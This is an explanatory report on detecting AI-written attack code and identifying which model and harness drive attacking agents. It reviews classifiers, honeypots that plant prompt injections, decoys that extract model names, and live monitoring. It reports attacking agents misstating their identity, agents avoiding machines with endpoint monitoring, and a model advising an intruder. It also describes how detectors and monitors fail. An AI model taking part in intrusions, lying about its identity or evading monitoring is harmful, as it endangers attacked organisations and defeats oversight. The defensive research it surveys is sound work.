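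These reports don't agree on what AI code looks like. Copilot counted elaborate structure as a sign of AI and IBM counted careful error handling, but Amazon counted simplistic structure and code that fails in unusual cases. Because the signs include opposites, an analyst who already suspects AI will usually find one that fits. The stronger clues are those a human author would have had reason to avoid, such as labelling a decoy. To measure their accuracy, the companies would need to test their analysts on malware whose authors are already known, and none reports having done so.

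### How a classifier scores code

A classifier is a program that assigns each file to a category, here human or AI. Some classifiers measure visible features, such as the share of lines that are comments. For others, developers take a language model that can already process code and train it further on labelled files to predict whether a file is "human" or "AI". A third approach needs no labelled examples and uses an ordinary language model to measure how predictable each token in a file is, on the theory that AI code is more predictable than human code.

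*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six detection methods based on predictability and found that they fail badly on code from recent models. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, each method caught less than 1% of the AI-written files on average. Flagging 1% of files at random would have done about as well.

Their own detector compares two versions of one small model. They trained one version on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token, the detector calculates:

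score = log(probability from the AI version) − log(probability from the human version)

Suppose the AI version gives a 20% chance that the next token will start a comment, and the human version gives 5%. If a comment starts there, that token scores log(0.20 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.39. A closing bracket to which both versions give a probability near 100% scores about zero. The detector averages the scores over the file and flags the file if the average is above a threshold.

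The subtraction matters because many tokens are easy to predict whoever wrote them. When Xu and colleagues used only the AI version's probabilities, a randomly chosen AI-written file scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The subtraction raised this to 84%.

### High scores that don't travel

Some published results look close to perfect. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, collected more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, with AI samples from 43 models. Their larger detector separated human from AI code with an average F1 score of 99.2 out of 100 across languages. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and is high only when both are. The detector correctly recognised 98% of human-written samples, which implies a false positive rate of about 2%. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text,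 recognised only 53% of the human code in a smaller sample.

The scores fall when the test code differs from the training code. A version that Orel and colleagues trained only on general-purpose code scored 99.3 on other general-purpose code, but 53.7 on solutions to programming contests. Scores were higher when the training and test languages were similar. A version trained only on Java scored 95.5 on C and C++, while one trained only on JavaScript scored 69.0 on Python.

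Task 13 of the 2026 edition of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, tested detectors on kinds of code that were absent from their training data. Entrants trained detectors on 500,000 snippets that solved algorithmic problems, about 91% of them in Python. The test added five new languages, along with research and production code.

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried three existing code models as the basis for a classifier. The competition used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI code. The models scored between 95 and 98 on familiar code but between 25 and 49 on a 1,000-snippet sample of the test set, where the lowest score was worse than random guessing would achieve.

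Other teams did better on the unfamiliar code. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, scored 78.9, against 30.5 for the competition's baseline. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a score of 84.5, down from 99.3 on familiar code. Their detector caught 93.8% of the AI snippets but wrongly flagged 24% of the human ones. They say that a person should review its results before anyone acts on them.

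Chauhan and Nur's detector has a false positive rate of 24%, so most of its flags would be wrong where AI code is uncommon. In a set of 10,000 files, 500 of them written by AI, it would catch about 469 of the AI files but also flag 2,280 human files, so only 17% of its flags would be right. The detector of Xu and colleagues, set to a 1% false positive rate, caught an average of 47.1% of AI files in their tests. In the same set of 10,000, it would catch about 236 AI files and wrongly flag 95 human ones, so 71% of its flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the AI files.

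Xu and colleagues' detector worked better on unfamiliar models than on unfamiliar datasets. They trained it on code from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, and its performance didn't drop when they tested it on four other models, including Kimi-K2.6. But all eight models had worked the same way, writing each program from a description of a human-written file. On the Droid collection, the best version of the detector caught only 14.5% of the AI code at a 1% false positive rate. After they trained it on Droid's own examples, it caught 94%.

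Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between human and AI code in these collections comes from how the researchers made each collection. A detector can learn the typical length or layout of the AI samples in one collection, which doesn't help it recognise AI code elsewhere. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) adds that thresholds need adjusting for each type of code, and that detectors tuned on older models may become less accurate as newer models write more like people. Droid may have this last weakness, since Orel and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because of cost.

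An investigator always works with code from outside the research datasets. Orel and colleagues and the SemEval organisers included no PowerShell or shell commands, yet Slopoly is a PowerShell script and intruders do much of their work in the shell. Droid also excludes samples that are shorter than six lines or whose documentation isn't clearly in English, which would have ruled out many single commands and the Chinese comment from the marimo intrusion.

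### Short snippets and shared authorship

A short snippet gives a detector less evidence. When Chauhan and Nur cut the text their detector could read from 512 tokens to 64, its score on familiar code fell from 99.3 to 94.6. The loss was modest, but they didn't repeat the test on unfamiliar languages, where the detector was already much weaker.

Xu and colleagues give a better estimate of how often short passages cause false alarms. They ran their detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. It wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of whole files, depending on the detector's version, but 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines. Errors on individual lines tend to cancel out over a long file, but a 15-line payload is too short for this to help much. The rate also varied by programming language, and in the worst one it was about ten times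 the overall figure.

Code that people and AI write together is even harder to recognise. Xu and colleagues created several kinds of mixed files and counted any file with some AI code as a positive. The table gives the results for the basic version of their detector, using a threshold they chose for overall accuracy rather than for a 1% false positive rate.

| How the file came about | Share that the detector flagged |
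|---|---|
| An unfamiliar model wrote it from a description | 89.6% |
| A model read a human file and wrote its own version | 89.3% |
| A model reorganised a human file in place | 50.6% |
| A person wrote the beginning and a model finished it | 26.3% |
| A person wrote most of it and a model filled gaps | 12.7% |
| People wrote all of it | 5.1% |

Human code dilutes the average score in a mixed file. The AI passages are also individually harder to recognise, because a model that continues someone's code picks up that person's naming and layout. A version of the detector that judges blocks separately before combining the results raised the figure for finished files from 26.3% to 49.0%, but it also flagged 7.7% of human files.

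Attackers have good reason to produce files that mix a model's code with someone else's. When a public exploit needs a small change for a new target, they can have a model make it, and most of the result is still the original author's work. The agent in Unit 42's logs started from a public exploit for Langflow. If it had edited only a few lines, a detector might well have missed the edits, and any heavy comments an analyst noticed in the file could have been written by whoever published the exploit.

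Xu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound, not an estimate of performance in real use. Their mixed files came from only a few models and prompts, and they had removed features such as licence notices.

### How much depends on comments and names

Much of the evidence that code was written by an AI is in its comments. Xu and colleagues recalculated their scores with different parts of each file left out, keeping the false positive rate at 1%.

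| Tokens that counted towards the score | Share of AI files caught |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 47.1% |
| Everything except comments | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 22.9% |
| Code tokens only | 6.4% |

Without the comments, the detector caught less than half as much AI-written code. It did slightly better with only the comments than with everything else. These figures may understate the comments' importance, because each token's score depends on the text before it, so a comment could still have influenced the scores of the code below it.

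The effect of removing comments looks much smaller on a measure that doesn't account for the false positive rate. Without comments, the chance that an AI file outscores a human one fell only from 84% to 80%. The detector could still rank most files sensibly, but many AI files no longer scored above nearly all human code. An investigator who wants to avoid false accusations depends on those high-scoring files, so code from a model that writes few comments will be hard to identify with confidence.

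Yotkova and colleagues reached a similar result with a much simpler tool. They began with about 30 features and kept two, the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. A classifier that applied at most two tests to these features scored 65.6 on the unfamiliar code, well above the three code models they had tried. Adding a few hand-written rules raised the score to 67.4, which placed it in the top 15% of entries. The simplicity probably helped, since the classifier could not memorise the habits of Python programmers. A score of 67.4 is still far too low to justify accusing a programmer of using AI.

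One of their rules, which resembles an investigator's search for leaked planning notes, flags a snippet when more than 30% of its lines are ordinary prose. On the training data, the rule wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human snippets and caught only 10.3% of AI ones. Stray prose is therefore strong evidence of AI authorship, but it is usually absent. Some of the prose probably came from chatbot replies that the organisers collected along with the code, so the detection rate for an agent's tool calls could be quite different.

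There is less evidence about names. Yotkova and colleagues measured how many verbs appear in function and variable names, and found that this added little. Chauhan and Nur trained their detector to give the same answer when generic labels replaced every name, number and piece of quoted text. Dropping that requirement lowered its score on familiar code by half a point. Neither result shows how well a detector would work if someone renamed everything in the files under test. Xu and colleagues found that spacing and layout contributed little, and the detector kept most of its ability after they standardised the formatting.

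Relying on comments can also mislead a detector. Chauhan and Nur describe two typical mistakes. Their detector labelled a two-line human function as AI, which they attribute to its brevity and lack of comments. It labelled a function by GPT-4 as human because the comments explained each step like a beginner's tutorial. An analyst using Google's or IBM's clues would probably have got both right. But the detector was trained on many real examples, including many commented programs by people, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a tutorial style as proof of AI.

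### An AI-written script can have a human operator

The firewall attacks are a clear example of a person running code that a model wrote, because Amazon could read the attacker's own notes. Models had written the tools and the step-by-step plans, but the attacker couldn't fix a failed exploit or find another route when a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim. A capable agent would have kept adapting, as JADEPUFFER's did after its failed login.

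Even in this case, an AI model chose some of the steps that the attacker carried out. At one point during the intrusion, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further in.

A tool's author and its operator can be different, as in the case of Slopoly. The script contacts the attackers' server every 50 seconds for a command, runs whatever comes back and returns the result. Its comments are not evidence of who was sending the commands. The group kept access to the compromised server this way for more than a week, and IBM recovered none of the commands. IBM classes the case as AI-assisted malware development, which it distinguishes from the use of agents. The phishing attachment and the zero-day script had even less to do with live operation. The attachment ran a fixed routine when someone opened it, and Google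 may have intervened before anyone used the exploit.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google describes, involves live control by a model. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which replies with an action and a position on the screen, and the program then performs the tap or swipe. These replies contain no comments or names to examine, but the program also stores a prompt that tells the model how to behave. That prompt is much stronger evidence of live AI control than a commented script would be, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

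Google found a suspected Chinese attacker using Hexstrike, an agent tool, against a Japanese technology company. The agent switched between existing programs, such as subfinder and httpx, based on its own reasoning. A classifier that examined those programs would be assessing code written by their human developers.

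## Can the text show which model is attacking?

IBM could not tell which model had written Slopoly. Unit 42 could name DeepSeek only because it had the attacker's logs and settings, which the owner of an attacked server does not have. An investigator who knew the model would mainly learn which company to ask for help. Unit 42 reports that OpenAI had already disabled an account linked to the same campaign, after its safeguards had blocked some of the requests.

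The model's name would reveal much less about who the attacker was. The attacker in Unit 42's case had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek, and many other people use the same models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) describes state-affiliated groups that more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work.

### Why a defender can't simply ask

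Researchers can often identify a model if they can question it. LLMmap, a method by Pasquini, asks an application eight fixed questions and infers the exact model version from the answers. LIDAR, a later method published in 2026, gives a coding agent specially designed tasks and infers the model from how the agent solves them. Both methods require the researcher to choose the model's instructions, but in an intrusion only the attacker can do that.

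Pasquini and colleagues call the defender's position "blind and passive" because the defender sees only the effects of the agent's actions and can't query the model. But the defender can leave text on the target for the agent to read.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt to identify AI agents by how they respond to hidden instructions. The research organisation Palisade began the project in 2024. It ran decoy servers at ten internet addresses and hid instructions for language models, a technique called prompt injection, in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. An ordinary attack program would not follow such an instruction. A person might, but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply, while the GPT-4o agents in Palisade's laboratory tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Palisade counted an attacker as a confirmed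 agent only if it both followed the instruction and responded quickly.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight possible agents. One of the attackers that followed the hidden instructions often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

The speed test would work badly on the intrusions of 2026. JADEPUFFER took 12 and 19 seconds on the steps of its login repair, so it would have looked human by Palisade's standard. The honeypot was also designed to detect agents, not to identify the models running them. Reworr and Volkov tried to make agents reveal their standing instructions, which worked in 40% of laboratory tests but failed with the fast-responding attacker they describe in detail.

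### Habits that distinguish models

Models have habits that show in their code. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve the same 2,869 programming problems in four languages, once with comments and once without. They trained a classifier to separate a model's style from the demands of the task. The classifier turns each program into a list of numbers, estimates what the four models' solutions to a problem share, subtracts it and classifies what remains.

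The classifier had an average F1 score of 92.9 on code without comments and 98.4 on code with them, for problems that were not in its training data. Random guessing would score about 25. Comments helped most when the programming language was not in the training data. A version trained on C, Go and Java scored 69.7 on Python code without comments and 93.5 with them. A model's English seems to vary less between programming languages than its coding style does.

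These scores come from favourable conditions. Guo and colleagues told the models to explain their code in comments, so the results show that models comment differently, but not that an attacking agent will leave any comments. The classifier also had only four possible answers and thousands of examples of each.

Some of the evidence of which model wrote the code lies outside the comments. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports 91% accuracy in identifying the model after minification, which strips out comments and unnecessary spacing, and 93% after a tool replaced the names in the code.

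Agents also write a lot of text in ordinary work. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, looked for distinguishing habits in 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. These are closer to the comments in an intrusion than text written for a researcher studying style, because the agents wrote them while working for their users. But pull requests are written for a project's maintainers, and a payload has no equivalent reader.

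Attacking agents leave shell commands even when they leave no comments or reasoning text. *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) used the commands that agents ran on a honeypot to identify the model family, such as DeepSeek or Qwen. According to Pasquini and colleagues, *Trace* named the correct family in 98% of sessions when choosing among seven models.

That figure may not hold for other attacks. Ediga and Chattopadhyay tested one model from each family in a single scenario, which resembled a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest with a hidden prize). The agents' task never varied, and the training and test sessions both came from that scenario, so a classifier could do well by learning how each model approached that one exercise.

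Choosing among seven candidates also makes the task easier, because the right answer is always on the list. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which studies agents that browse websites, describes a stricter test. It leaves one agent at a time out of the training data, and the classifier has to label that agent's sessions "unknown". Defenders need this ability because nobody has a complete list of the models that attackers use. The study also assumes that the website's owner already knows the visitor is an agent. An investigator who hasn't established this first could attribute a human's attack to a model.

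### Decoys that require an answer

In *Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues use decoy services to draw evidence out of the agent instead of waiting for it to reveal something by chance. The decoys offer something worth stealing, such as login keys, but release it only after the agent has supplied useful evidence. The title refers to a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth".

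Some of the decoys require the agent to state which model it is, as if this were a routine part of connecting to the service. Others also require ordinary prose. One poses as an internal desk that approves changes to a company's systems and requires documents such as a plan for the change and a notice to staff. An agent trying to get the keys has a reason to write these, and models differ in the wording, organisation and details they use.

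Pasquini and colleagues automated the design of the decoys. Claude Opus 5 built a draft, several agents attacked it, and another agent judged whether the resulting records could be used to tell the attackers apart. The system then asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a decoy, and used their answers to revise the design. The finished decoys therefore collect the kind of text that the researchers had already found to be revealing.

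#### What agents say they are

The agents gave many false names, even though nobody had told them to hide their identity. In 32% of attacks, the agent gave at least one false name, and in 25% it gave both a true and a false one. Most of the false names were placeholders or the names of models that are no longer available. Thirteen of the 15 models in the study identified themselves at least once as an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

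In one attack, Grok-4.6 sent 123 declarations of its identity, using 69 different names and spellings. One declaration gave its true name, and the first and last named GPT-4o.

Pasquini and colleagues found that a simple rule resolves most of this confusion. The rule ignores placeholders and a list of commonly borrowed names, then accepts the first real model name that remains. It identified the right model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% when the first name was accepted without filtering. That 89% covers almost every attack in which the agent gave its true name.

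An investigator should be cautious about a model name found in a payload. Of the 16,925 declarations the decoys collected, almost half named a model other than the one that wrote them. A comment or connection setting that mentions GPT-4o could be wrong in the same way.

#### How the classifier compares writing

When an agent gives no usable name, the system examines its prose. The classifier breaks each word into sequences of two to five characters, such as "ro", "oll", "back" and "lback" from "rollback", without interpreting the text. It gives more weight to sequences that are frequent in a given piece of writing but rare in the collection as a whole. Each piece becomes a long list of these weights, and the classifier averages the lists over everything the agent wrote in the attack.

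The researchers had already run attacks with known models and stored an average for each one. The classifier picks the model *m* with the highest value of:

similarity = cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

Here f is the average for the new attack, Tₘ is the stored average for model *m*, and μ is the average over all the stored attacks. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, such as words they all use because of the decoy's subject. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

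Suppose only two sequences mattered, one from "rollback" and one from "backout". After the subtraction, the new attack has the values (0.3, −0.1), model A has (0.6, −0.2) and model B has (−0.2, 0.4). The new attack's values are in the same proportion as model A's, so their similarity is 1. Its similarity to model B is about −0.71, so the classifier picks model A.

More elaborate methods did no better on known models and worse on new ones. The simple method also lets a defender add a newly released model by recording a few of its attacks, without retraining. But if the attacker is a model nobody has added, the method still returns the nearest known one, because it has no equivalent of the "unknown" label in *Known By Their Actions*.

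### Results for names and for writing

The main experiment used 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. The only exception was Claude Opus 5, which ran only in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each attack had one of seven aims, such as gaining access, collecting passwords, copying data or getting in quietly, and each aim was worded in five ways. The core experiments included six attacks for each pairing of model and harness.

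They also tested whether the classifier worked on unfamiliar attacks. In one test, they trained it without any attacks that had a particular aim, then tested it only on those attacks. In another, they held out all attacks that used a particular harness. These tests are a much better guide to real use than Trace's single scenario.

| Evidence | Decoy tool server | Decoy change desk | Decoy login server |
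|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing alone, familiar aims and harnesses | 45% | 54% | No prose collected |
| Writing alone, unfamiliar aim | 36% | 54% | No prose collected |
| Writing alone, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% | No prose collected |
| Name and writing combined | 90–91% | 92% | No prose collected |

The combined figure of 90% to 92% depends mostly on agents stating their names. The system uses the writing only when there is no acceptable name, which adds two or three percentage points. The rows for writing alone apply to someone who has only an attacker's prose, and there the system was right in 36% to 54% of attacks.

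That is still far better than guessing among 15 candidates, which would be right about 7% of the time. The correct model was among the classifier's top three choices in 54% to 78% of attacks. A shortlist of three could help an investigator decide which providers to contact, even if the top choice alone is too unreliable to publish. The researchers also counted some attacks as failures because the agent wrote nothing, so the classifier may be somewhat more accurate when there is text to examine.

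Accuracy varied widely by model. With familiar aims and harnesses, accuracy from writing alone was 81% for Grok-4.6's attacks but only 21% for GLM-5.3's. It was 38% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 35% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek results matter because DeepSeek was the model in Unit 42's logs and reportedly in the attack on Jesta Security.

Several differences probably explain why these results are lower than Guo and colleagues' scores of over 90. Pasquini and colleagues had far fewer examples of each model and had to distinguish 15 models instead of four. Some of the 15 were closely related, such as the two from DeepSeek. Their agents also pursued different aims, whereas Guo and colleagues' models all solved the same problems. An intrusion is more like Pasquini and colleagues' test, which was the harder of the two.

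Even the lower scores may be optimistic, because the researchers tuned the decoys using the five models that were hardest to tell apart and then included those five in the final test. The scores are also imprecise. For example, the decoy tool server's 36% score on unfamiliar aims could plausibly be between 26% and 48%.

The name an agent gives is also reliable only if the attacker cooperates. When the researchers told agents to lie about their names, most did, but their writing still helped identify the model.

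### The decline of prompt injection

Palisade's approach of hiding instructions for the agent no longer seems to work well for identifying the attacking model. Pasquini and colleagues compared it with their own approach on otherwise similar decoys, running three attacks with each of five models on every version. The agents gave their true name in 14 of 15 attacks on the decoy that required a name to connect, but in none of the 30 attacks on two versions that used prompt injection.

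The injected text asked for a name and gave an address for replies. The agents sent 27 replies, but these were empty, contained a placeholder or repeated a false name that the researchers had put in the injection. Every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and some then warned their operator about a possible trap. When the same request was part of the connection process, no agent treated it as hostile during the attack.

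In Palisade's 2024 laboratory tests, a similar injection changed the behaviour of GPT-4o agents every time. The tests aren't strictly comparable, because Palisade was usually trying to make the agent do something other than state its name. Pasquini and colleagues also copied the wording of their injection from a well-known public test, which newer models may have learned to recognise. The published injection failed with five current models, but a defender who wrote a new one might do better.

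The two approaches are also less distinct than the results suggest, because both put text in front of an agent to influence what it does. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their decoys differ because they give the model no separate instruction and leave its task intact. The agent supplies its name because it can't get the keys otherwise.

### Identifying the harness

An agent's writing is of little help in identifying its harness, the software that runs the model. Pasquini and colleagues found that the harness influences what an agent writes much less than the model does, so they looked for differences in how harnesses operate. Some harnesses hide passwords before the model can read them. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run, and in whether they carry out several tool calls at once or one after another. A decoy can detect some of these differences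 from the requests it receives.

The researchers studied the source code of about twenty harnesses and wrote their rules before running the test. Using these rules, they identified the correct harness in 92% of attacks, choosing among Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. This was a separate experiment with six models, so the figure can't be combined with the 90% to 92% for identifying models to estimate how often a defender would identify both correctly.

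Clear evidence settled 44% of the attacks, and the rules were right every time. Another 47% depended on weaker signs that a model could also have produced. For example, tool calls that arrive one at a time might reflect a limit in the harness, or the model might have asked for only one. Three of the errors arose this way, and three more came from sessions too short to give a clear answer. Claude Code's result is also hard to interpret, because Claude Opus 5 was the only model that used it and no other harness ran that model.

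Agents could also state their harness, as they stated their model. The names they gave were right in 85% of attacks on the change desk and 81% on the login server.

### Forms on an industrial decoy

*Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026) also found that agents disclosed more through routine procedures than in answers to questions. Its decoy imitates an industrial controller, a computer that operates equipment such as pumps. A filter checks each request. If it classifies an agent as hostile, it diverts the agent to a simulated copy that accepts harmful commands without any physical effect.

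The agents had orders to damage the equipment, with one of four levels of secrecy: no secrecy instructions, a rule against revealing anything, a warning about honeypots, or a false identity as a maintenance technician. In a preliminary test with 360 agents, direct questions drew genuine disclosures only from agents with the false identity, who revealed information by repeating their instructions. Requests presented as device operations or diagnostic forms got answers from every group, at rates from 48% to 98%.

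Dell'Omo and Voltani attribute this to the secrecy rules being about speech. An agent ordered not to reveal its instructions may not treat a form from a machine as a request to reveal them. This fits *Say Shibboleth*, where agents resisted the injected request for a name but accepted the same request as part of a connection.

The answers were often untrue, however. In the main experiment, 2,400 agents submitted 1,621 forms, and the operators and organisations they named were made up, such as "ABC Corporation". Dell'Omo and Voltani place more trust in the field for the agent's software, where the agents consistently named pymodbus, a Python library for communicating with industrial controllers. The researchers treat this as an involuntary clue to the attacker's real tools.

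That conclusion is doubtful. The agents' tools for the controller only read and changed its settings, so an agent may have been unable to find out which library its harness used. Pymodbus is also an obvious guess for a model whose training covered such controllers. The agents' answers took nine forms, with different version numbers, although all the agents were part of the same experiment. If they were guessing, their agreement on the library shows only that they shared a model.

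The forms also listed the settings the agents had changed. That information is easier to trust, but a defender can get it from the decoy's own records.

The study can't show whether such forms would distinguish one model from another, because all 2,400 agents used the same version of Llama 3.3, whose developers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The study helps with identifying models only by showing how a decoy can get an agent to write something.

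### Comments that nobody asked for

The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* collect several passages of the same kind from every agent that cooperates, so the classifier compares one staff notice with another. Comments in real payloads are shorter, cover whatever the attacker is doing, and may be absent. Nobody has shown that the classifier's 36% to 54% accuracy would hold for comments.

Measuring that accuracy would require comments from many models carrying out similar attacks in various harnesses. Pasquini and colleagues have some suitable material because their decoy login server recorded every command, but they haven't yet tried to identify models from those commands. Such a test could show whether Trace's 98% holds for more models and more varied aims, and how much the comments help identify the model.

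The amount of text matters too. The Chinese comment in the marimo intrusion is one short line, which gives a classifier very few character sequences to compare. JADEPUFFER left more than 600 payloads, and their comments together might be a useful sample. Even then, an investigator would need stored examples of similar writing from the model that wrote them.

Adding comments improved Guo and colleagues' classifier in all four languages, which is a reason to expect some signal in unprompted comments. But an investigator with only a few lines from an unknown attacker has much weaker evidence than they had. The investigator could reasonably use a match as a lead when contacting a provider, but not as grounds for announcing that a particular model was responsible.

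### From the laboratory to real attacks

Most organisations don't run decoys like these, and an attacker may go straight to a production server. The decoys also work only if the agent finds them, considers them worthwhile and completes several steps. An agent that leaves early may not give a name or leave any writing.

Real attackers will use models that aren't in the researchers' collection. Pasquini and colleagues could include few of the most capable proprietary models because safety restrictions stopped those models from carrying out the attacks. They tested Claude Opus 5 through a programme that gives approved security researchers wider access. Criminals who get around the restrictions could use models with no stored examples.

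An attack may also involve more than one model. If two models wrote different parts of it, the classifier would treat their combined writing as one sample and might identify either of them or a third. Separating the sessions first would help, but the defender may not know where one model stopped and another started.

Pasquini and colleagues have begun deploying their decoys on the internet on a small scale and have already recorded real attacks. In one, the system identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was part of the laboratory tests, so the system almost certainly identified the model from a name that the agent gave. A defender who has no stored writing from a new model can therefore still learn its name, but cannot check it independently without the attacker's logs or the provider's records.

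## Can this text be used to catch an attack while it is running?

In the intrusions described so far, investigators studied the comments after they had collected the code. None of the investigators reports that anyone first noticed the attack because of a comment. Whether a comment could have given the first warning depends on how a defender uses the text.

In live alerting, a monitoring system reads code as it arrives and raises an alarm based on its comments and reasoning text. In triage, other rules have already raised the alarms, perhaps because a program was deleting databases, and the text helps an analyst decide which to look at first. In a later investigation, the analyst has time to decode everything and check it against other records.

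The public evidence best supports using this text to investigate an attack afterwards. The comments in JADEPUFFER's payloads are good evidence of AI authorship, and nobody needed to read them within seconds. Sorting is a plausible use, but nobody seems to have measured it. No published study appears to have measured live detection from comments alone. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on stored code, not on commands arriving during an attack. Pasquini and colleagues used text from attacks, but they collected it on decoys and analysed it offline. Decoys also have few legitimate visitors, so they avoid most of the false alarms that a working server would produce.

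Some practitioners are more confident. In *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, Trent (2026) calls AI-written comments and reasoning increasingly "reliable signals" of an autonomous agent, and suggests searching for tutorial-style comments near code that encrypts files or deletes data. He gives no error rates. Most of his advice applies after an attack, since he recommends starting with recovered code and command lines.

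### What a live alert requires

To catch an attack while it is running, a monitoring system has to capture the text and send it for analysis immediately, and attackers can partly control whether this happens. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The group's agents avoided machines with endpoint detection and response software, which records activity and can block it. Any comments they wrote would therefore have tended to be on the machines with the poorest records of activity.

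Some commands contain no explanatory text to capture. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools. A one-line command that starts one of these tools rarely includes a comment.

The system then has to decode what it has captured. JADEPUFFER's Base64 encoding, for example, turns the comment `# list tables` into `IyBsaXN0IHRhYmxlcw==`, so a search for "tables" would miss it. Decoding is fast, but the system first has to find the encoded part of each request, and harmless software uses Base64 too.

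Judging the text is harder. A search for suspicious phrases is fast but crude. A language model can consider the context, but running one on every command would be slow and expensive. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that Uber uses to monitor its own AI agents. As a compromise, it combines a fast first check with closer reasoning about context, and it handles more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, it caught 67% of attacks with no false alarms.

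Uber's system shows that live monitoring of agents is practical when a company can collect detailed records from them, but a company can't do that with an intruder's agent. The benchmark's 302 tasks, some of which were attacks, are also too few to show how many false alarms to expect. Even zero errors in 302 harmless tasks would still be consistent with a false positive rate of about 1%, or 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions.

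Finally, someone or something has to act before the damage is done. JADEPUFFER's most incriminating comment, about "High-ROI databases to drop", was in the payload that deleted them, so an alarm triggered by it would have sounded as the deletion began. To prevent the loss, the system would have had to hold the code until it had checked the text, which would also delay harmless code. Earlier comments would have given more warning, but a neutral label such as "Create new admin user" would not justify an alarm.

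Defenders can also divert an attacker instead of blocking it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests a system that plants bait in a web application and, once it confirms that a visitor is an attacker, sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. In the paper's experiments with ARTEX, the attackers compromised no real targets when the bait was in place. The system responds during an attack, but it relies on what agents do with the bait, not on comments in their code.

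### How much time defenders have

Agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for human attackers, according to Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike. Columbus (2026) quotes him in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, along with several other estimates of attack speeds. In July, an agent completed a whole attack on an Amazon decoy in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. An agent attacking an Argentine healthcare organisation switched methods 29 seconds after security controls blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse) from the server that manages the network's accounts.

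Amazon's security chief said that the agent on the decoy could respond in under half a second, "which no human could". But it can't have kept up that speed throughout, because the decoy logged 94 events, or about one every eight seconds. Eight seconds is enough time for software to check a short script, but not for a person to read an alert, understand it and disconnect a machine.

Some of the fastest recorded attacks may not have involved agents. In CrowdStrike's 2026 report, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, a measure the company calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds, but CrowdStrike's chief executive now describes that case as "human speed with better tools". CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without attributing the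 speed to an agent. A rule that triggers only on AI-written text would therefore miss some of the intrusions that defenders most urgently need to stop.

The September breach of DIVD, the Dutch security organisation, shows that an earlier alarm doesn't necessarily stop an attack. According to Columbus, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain the attack. Even an instant alert from a comment would have saved only 19 minutes out of about 28 hours. DIVD relies on volunteers, who had to assemble in person, so a company with staff on duty all night should respond much faster. But an attack as fast as the one on Amazon's decoy would have finished six minutes before DIVD's alarm.

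Live alerts are therefore most useful if software can act on them without waiting for a person. That requires a low false positive rate, because each false alarm would interrupt somebody's work.

### Legitimate agents write in the same way

The main obstacle is that many companies run their own AI agents, which write comments for the same reasons attackers' agents do and are sometimes the same product. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike named Claude Code in all four of the agent campaigns it described in October. Claude Code is also popular among ordinary programmers. CrowdStrike discovered the agents in those campaigns because the attackers had left their files exposed online, so it didn't have to distinguish an attacker's comments from a programmer's.

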